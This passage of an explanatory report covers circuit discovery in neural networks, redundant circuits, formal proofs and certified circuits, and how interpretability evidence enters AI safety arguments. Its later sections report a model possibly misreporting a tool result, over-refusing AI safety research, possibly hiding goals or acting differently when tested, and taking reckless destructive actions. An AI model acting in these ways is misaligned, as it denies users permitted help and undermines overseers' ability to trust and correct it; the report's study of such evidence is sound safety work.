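The circuits found in 20 searches averaged 929 edges but had only 11 in common. Those 11 edges alone still gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP to head L10H7 and then to the output.

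L10H7 is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the right name's score in the intact model. It probably succeeds here because its queries and keys receive no input, so it spreads its attention evenly and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" is suppressed more and "Mary" scores higher. If this explanation is correct, the tiny circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

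The three edges are indispensable in some tests but not in others. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing one edge already blocks the chain, so the drop in accuracy after removing a second must involve other paths through the same edges. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for the task as a whole, but they did find good ones when they searched separately on sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary".

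Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect such alternatives. For example, ten edges have 252 subsets of five. If a test can distinguish only 100 different outputs, at least two of those subsets must give outputs that the test can't tell apart. A real model has far more subsets, and with enough of them, some matching pairs will have few edges in common. However, this counting shows only that two circuits match each other. The proof assumes that they also match the full model.

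Each additional test prompt multiplies the number of outputs that a test can distinguish, so stricter tests should leave fewer alternative circuits. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used another search method, fits this prediction. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

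### One mechanism or several

Researchers can test whether two circuits with different edges carry out the same computation by running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

Makou and colleagues did this for their circuits for continuing repeated sequences of rare or common tokens. They used five sets of prompts, four for different ranges of token frequency and one with a natural mixture. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one set. Adding these edges to the shared core helped on the other four sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own set, depending on the model. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three repetitions of the search, so most of them reflect chance in the search.

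The evidence is less clear in the largest model. Circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on common tokens scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the edges of the others. They also copied the model's internal state from prompts with tokens of one frequency to prompts with tokens of another, and in all but the smallest model the answer transferred with it at least 94% of the time. But copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the finished answer, so the result is little evidence of how the model computed that answer.

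The opposite mistake is to assume that one circuit is one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a circuit search on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition, so the model appears to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. A researcher who saw only this circuit's high faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it mixed two mechanisms.

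The paper then looks for the same problem within single tasks. It varies the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tests each variant's circuit on related variants, which gives 136 pairs of circuits across three models. Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way result may only mean that one circuit contains the other.

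Edge overlap was a poor guide to these outcomes:

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Do they work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and common tokens, Pythia-410M | 0.43 | Yes, with 92–97% accuracy |
| Two different rules, Makou and colleagues' control networks | 0.21 | No |
| Task variants, 43 pairs | 0.54 (median) | Yes |
| Task variants, 86 pairs | 0.55 (median) | In one direction |
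| Task variants, 7 pairs | 0.45 (median) | No |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions overlapped slightly more than the interchangeable Pythia circuits. The studies used different models and search methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but no single overlap cut-off would separate pairs of circuits that share a mechanism from pairs that don't.

To avoid mixing mechanisms, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes sorting the prompts before the search. The method scores every edge on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs, 87% to 100% of the prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. In these tests, the researchers set the number of groups to the known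 number of variants, which they would not know for a new task.

### A procedure for finding alternatives

How thorough a search should be depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. A claim that the model reaches its answer through particular components needs more. For such a claim, a researcher could:

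1. Fix the prompts, the tests and the pass mark before searching, and include the full model's probabilities among the things to match.
2. Find a circuit that passes and reduce it to a minimal sufficient set.
3. Search again with the whole set excluded, to look for a disjoint alternative.
4. Search again with only one of its components excluded at a time, to look for alternatives that overlap with it.
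5. Test every circuit on new prompts and on the other circuits' prompts.
6. Report all the circuits, how often each component appears in them, and how many searches failed.

The fourth step matters because alternatives often overlap. If any two of components A, B and C can do the job, a search that excludes both A and B will fail. But excluding only A leaves B and C, and excluding only B leaves A and C.

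Repeating the fourth step on every new circuit, while keeping earlier exclusions in place, would eventually find every minimal sufficient set. This works because any other minimal set must lack at least one component of the first, or it would not be minimal. But the search must always find a circuit when one exists, and practical methods don't guarantee this. They can also return different circuits just because the sample of prompts changed, so repeating the search without exclusions helps show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

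### What the circuits share

In the example with A, B and C, each pair of circuits shares one component, but no component is in all three. The shared part can also disappear just because a researcher runs more searches. Suppose one step of a computation can use either of two edges, and each search picks one at random. Every circuit then includes the step, but the chance that they all use the same edge is 1 in 16 for five searches and about 1 in 500,000 for 20.

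In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to the circuits from all five sets of prompts recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while edges present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99%. Keeping the edges that appear in most circuits is therefore often more informative than taking the intersection. But if three interchangeable edges each appear in a third of the circuits, the majority set will include none of them and will lack the step they perform.

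A description of the roles that heads play may hold even when no list of edges does. In the three largest Pythia models, induction heads were overrepresented in the part of the circuit shared across all five sets of prompts. In Pythia-410M, seven of the eight induction heads were in this shared part. A researcher could claim that the model copies sequences with induction heads without claiming that it needs any particular connection between them.

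### The cost of searching

Each additional component doubles the number of subsets. At 1,000 subsets per second, testing every subset takes about 4 seconds for 12 neurons, 19 hours for 26 heads and 35 years for 40 heads. The list of results can also be too long to use, since 26 components can have as many as 10.4 million minimal sufficient sets.

Searching without testing every subset takes less compute, but still a lot. Makou and colleagues' full extraction process took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. At that rate, excluding the 26 heads of the name-task circuit one at a time would take about 260 GPU-hours, and following up any new circuits would add to that. Most researchers will therefore have to stop early. They can then report that a given number of searches found no alternative, but not that the circuit is unique.

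## Stating a circuit claim for a safety argument

A safety argument gives reasons why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer claims in such an argument that four attention heads "are the refusal circuit". This could mean that each head pushes the model towards refusing, that the four together are enough to produce a refusal, that the model can't refuse without them, or that they matter more than other heads. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own test.

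### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence that holds in every ordering | What it still depends on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component pushes towards the behaviour | It raises the score whichever other components have already changed | Replacement value, output measure | A combination in which it clearly lowers the score |
| A set is enough | The behaviour remains after replacing everything outside the set | Replacement value, any parts left in place | A prompt in the stated range on which the set fails |
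| A set is necessary | The behaviour stops after replacing the whole set, with everything else free to respond | Replacement value, prompts | A prompt on which the behaviour continues without the set |
| Nothing outside the set can produce the behaviour | No combination of outside components produces it on any input in the stated range | The range of inputs and of values each component may take | One combination and one input that produce it |
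| One component matters more than another | From every shared starting point, changing it has the larger effect | Baseline, units | A starting point from which the other has the larger effect |

Among the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues tested, L8H6 meets the standard in the top row and L9H6 doesn't.

Claims that a set is sufficient or necessary don't depend on an order, because the researcher replaces a whole group at once. They depend on the replacement values, as the name-task circuit showed, so a developer who calls a set "enough" has to say which values were used. A sufficient set may be unnecessary if a disjoint set also works, so a claim of necessity needs its own test, such as the kill and net scores.

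Two components can have a clear ranking even if their ranges overlap. In the example with two bread shops, the price contributes between 10 and 40, and the loaves per shop contribute between 20 and 60. But from the same starting point, the loaves always add more than the price, 20 against 10 with one shop and 40 against 20 with two. The difference between two components' Shapley values is a weighted average of such gaps, here (10 + 20) / 2 = 15, so the loaves also have the higher Shapley value.

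A set of components can be necessary for a behaviour in the intact model even though components outside the set can also produce it. Suppose component A would produce a harmful answer but component B blocks A, and a separate circuit produces the same answer. Disabling that circuit stops the answer, so the circuit is necessary. But if an unusual prompt or later training switches B off, A will produce the answer without the circuit.

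### Why averages cannot show absence

Suppose any one of 20 components is enough to produce a forbidden output. In each ordering, the component switched on first gets all the credit. Each component is first in 5% of orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 5%. A researcher who ignores components below 10% would discard all 20 and conclude that nothing in the model produces the output.

As with two components, the shares also don't show how many components an engineer must disable. Here the engineer must disable all 20, but disabling one would be enough if the output needed every component. Sampling can also miss a component entirely, because in 50 random orderings a given component has about an 8% chance of never coming first, which would make its estimated share zero.

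An average over prompts can hide a failure too. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of a model's average performance on a behaviour that is lost when a researcher replaces a set of components. If the replacement stops an output on 999 of 1,000 prompts, the score is 99.9%, but the model still produces the output on the remaining prompt.

To show that nothing outside a set can produce a behaviour, a researcher needs an upper bound on the behaviour that holds for every combination of outside components and every input in the stated range. If adding a component never weakens the behaviour, testing all the outside components together is enough. If components suppress one another, as in the example with A and B, a smaller combination may produce the behaviour even when the full set does not. The 118 heads outside the name-task circuit have about 3 × 10³⁵ combinations,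 too many to test one by one.

Inputs are just as hard to cover. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no forbidden output, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way, not to prompts written to cause a failure. Even at 0.1%, a system that answers a million prompts a day could produce 1,000 forbidden outputs daily.

### Proving a bound

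For some small networks, software can prove a bound on how much a circuit's output differs from the full network's without testing every case. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, joined a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, then checked whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the examples.

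They compared this with an ordinary search that tests only sampled images. Each row below summarises 100 circuits found by each method.

| Images | Sampled search: circuits that hold for all nearby images | Proved search: same measure | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
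| GTSRB, traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet, views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits were only 0.7 to 3.3 components larger on average. Most circuits from the sampled search therefore failed on some input very close to the images on which they had passed.

A second version of the proof varies the replacement values instead. For each example, the outside components may take any values they would have on a nearby image. If the output always stays within the tolerance, the outside components cannot change it by more than that on these examples. A claim of absence needs this kind of bound, but this one only covers replacement values that all come from the same image.

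Hadad and colleagues also show how to find the smallest circuit using blocking sets. A set of components is a blocking set if every circuit that contains none of them fails. In the earlier example with three edges, A works alone, and B and C work only together. The smallest blocking sets are A with B and A with C, so an engineer has to remove both edges in one of these pairs to stop the behaviour. The smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is A, which is also the smallest circuit.

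This link requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad enough test if the components can take any combination of their individually possible values. Real activations often fail this condition, for example when the joint values of two neurons lie within a circle. The method also depends on verifiers, which limits it to small networks for now, and the experiments covered only image models.

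Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of how a model works to bound the whole model's accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

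| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the head's attention from what it copies | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. But these worst cases add up. If ten unexplained parts can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, whereas random movements of that size would typically add up to about 0.3. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle to short proofs.

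Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reached the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a variant with simpler attention and activation rules, removed layer normalisation and replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs. A circuit with three edges then passed four checks on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set:

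- It made the same choice as a reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the prompt did not affect the choice.
- Removing any edge changed the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice survived any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream.

These results apply to the rebuilt model and those prompts. Somani does not claim that the original model uses this circuit or that it lacks redundant routes. A very similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, needed all 144 heads for an exact match. After a program was installed in a smaller model, further training restored the right answers but bypassed the program. A developer who disables a circuit and then continues training could face the same problem.

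*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that formal methods certify how a model or a circuit behaves. None of these proofs identifies a single true circuit.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which is about the list of components. It addresses the problem that a search may return a different circuit after a small change to the examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

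1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Certify a component as inside the circuit if it reliably appears in more than a set share of runs, such as 95%, and as outside if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out.

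Suppose someone now adds, removes or swaps one example. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes the affected example anyway, so the result stays the same. At most 40% of the votes can change, and a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%. The same argument gives the number of changes that a majority is certain to survive:

*r* = log(1.5 − threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

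With a threshold of 95%, *r* is 1 if the deletion probability is 60% and 59 if it is 99%.

Anani and colleagues say that a certified component is guaranteed to be certified again after the change, but their proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. For example, a search might include a component unless one particular photograph is in the dataset. Without the photograph, the component appears in every run. After someone adds the photograph, the component appears only in the 60% of runs that delete it. The component still has a majority, but the method would now abstain.

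A stable circuit can also be wrong. A search that always returned the first layer would get a perfect certificate on any dataset.

In tests on ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of images correctly, while the ordinary search's best circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Those circuits favour the right class much more strongly than the model does, so they don't explain the model's errors.

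In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit got every name-task prompt right with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for an EAP-IG circuit. On a version of the later-year task, both methods' circuits were always right, and certification reduced the circuit from 4% of the edges to 1%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because Anani and colleagues picked the best settings for each language task.

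The later-year circuit has a certified radius of 50 changes in a dataset of only 100 prompts. This required deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. The result therefore depends partly on how the software handles an empty sample.

The method is fast enough for larger models. In the image experiments, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search because the software stored each image's scores and reused them. A developer could use the method to show that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples, but would still need to test separately whether the circuit is sufficient or necessary.

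### Internal evidence in laboratories' reports

AI companies already use evidence from inside their models in the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

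Anthropic computed an attribution graph and found two competing routes to the answer. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, which prevailed, ran from an answer the model had calculated while reading the question, through a feature for numbers ending in 91. Anthropic concluded that the model gave its own answer instead of the tool's because of this earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

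The researchers then examined what happened after the model wrote "491", using three further checks:

- Features for deception and mistakes became active.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal states in words, described the answer as deceptive.
- When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?"

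Anthropic inferred that the model registered the discrepancy after giving the answer. These checks agree with one another, but they concern the period after the substitution. The system card doesn't describe a direct test of the graph, which would be to suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and see whether the model then reported 492.

The graph supports the claim that an earlier calculation pushed the model towards 491 on this prompt. One graph is not enough to conclude that deception played no part, because a graph can omit causes through error nodes, pruning and frozen attention patterns, and other prompts may involve other causes.

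Internal evidence is more convincing in the same report's study of refusals. Earlier Claude models refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Small changes to the wording often avoided a refusal, which suggested the model was mistaking the requests for misuse. In one refused request, features for harmful and deceptive content were active on the user's words, before the model began its answer. The behavioural tests and the internal evidence support the same explanation, and the internal evidence also gives developers an idea of what to correct.

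The researchers also considered whether the model's stated reason for refusing was a cover story. They found no features for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the request. This is weaker evidence, because the features they examined may not include the relevant ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a safety argument can depend on that difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring and outside testing had found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain", partly because the model may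 behave differently when it detects a test.

Without the claim about hiding, finding no evidence of dangerous goals doesn't show that the model has none. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Later reports follow a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests showed that the model took these actions, and the internal evidence made an innocent misunderstanding less likely. With Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series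 of incidents during cybersecurity tests, rather than a new finding about the model's internals.

Barez and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. On present evidence, this caution seems right for claims of absence. Internal evidence can strongly support a claim that a particular mechanism contributed to a behaviour if an intervention and a behavioural test both support it too.

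### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a bank's developer writes: "We found the four attention heads that make our assistant reveal account numbers and disabled them, so it can no longer reveal any." With invented results, a defensible version could be:

> We replaced the outputs of heads A, B, C and D with their means over 5,000 ordinary customer prompts. On 3,000 new prompts drawn from our test distribution, the assistant revealed no account numbers, compared with 1,240 before the change. With 95% confidence, the rate on such prompts is below 0.1%. Disabling any three of the four heads still left some disclosures. In 40 searches that excluded these heads, we found no other circuit that produced disclosures, but we have not shown that none exists. A separate filter removes account numbers from the assistant's output.

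The developer would need to run these tests:

1. **Joint removal:** disable all four heads on the new prompts, with the rest of the model free to respond.
2. **Combinations:** test all 16 combinations of the four heads, to check whether any three would be enough to disable and whether any head ever reduces disclosures.
3. **Controls:** disable random sets of four heads, and measure the effect of the chosen four on other tasks.
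4. **Replacement values:** repeat the main test with values from other prompts.
5. **Alternatives:** search for other circuits without the four heads, including searches with possible suppressing heads disabled.
6. **Attacks:** have testers try to extract account numbers through unusual wording, other languages and long conversations, and report the results separately, because the 0.1% bound does not cover them.
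7. **Updates:** repeat the tests after any further training, which could restore the behaviour by another route.
8. **Filter:** test the filter with the four heads active, so that the evidence for it does not depend on the circuit claim.

A critic could refute the original claim with a single disclosed account number. To refute the revised bound, they would have to show that the disclosure rate on prompts from the stated distribution is above 0.1%.
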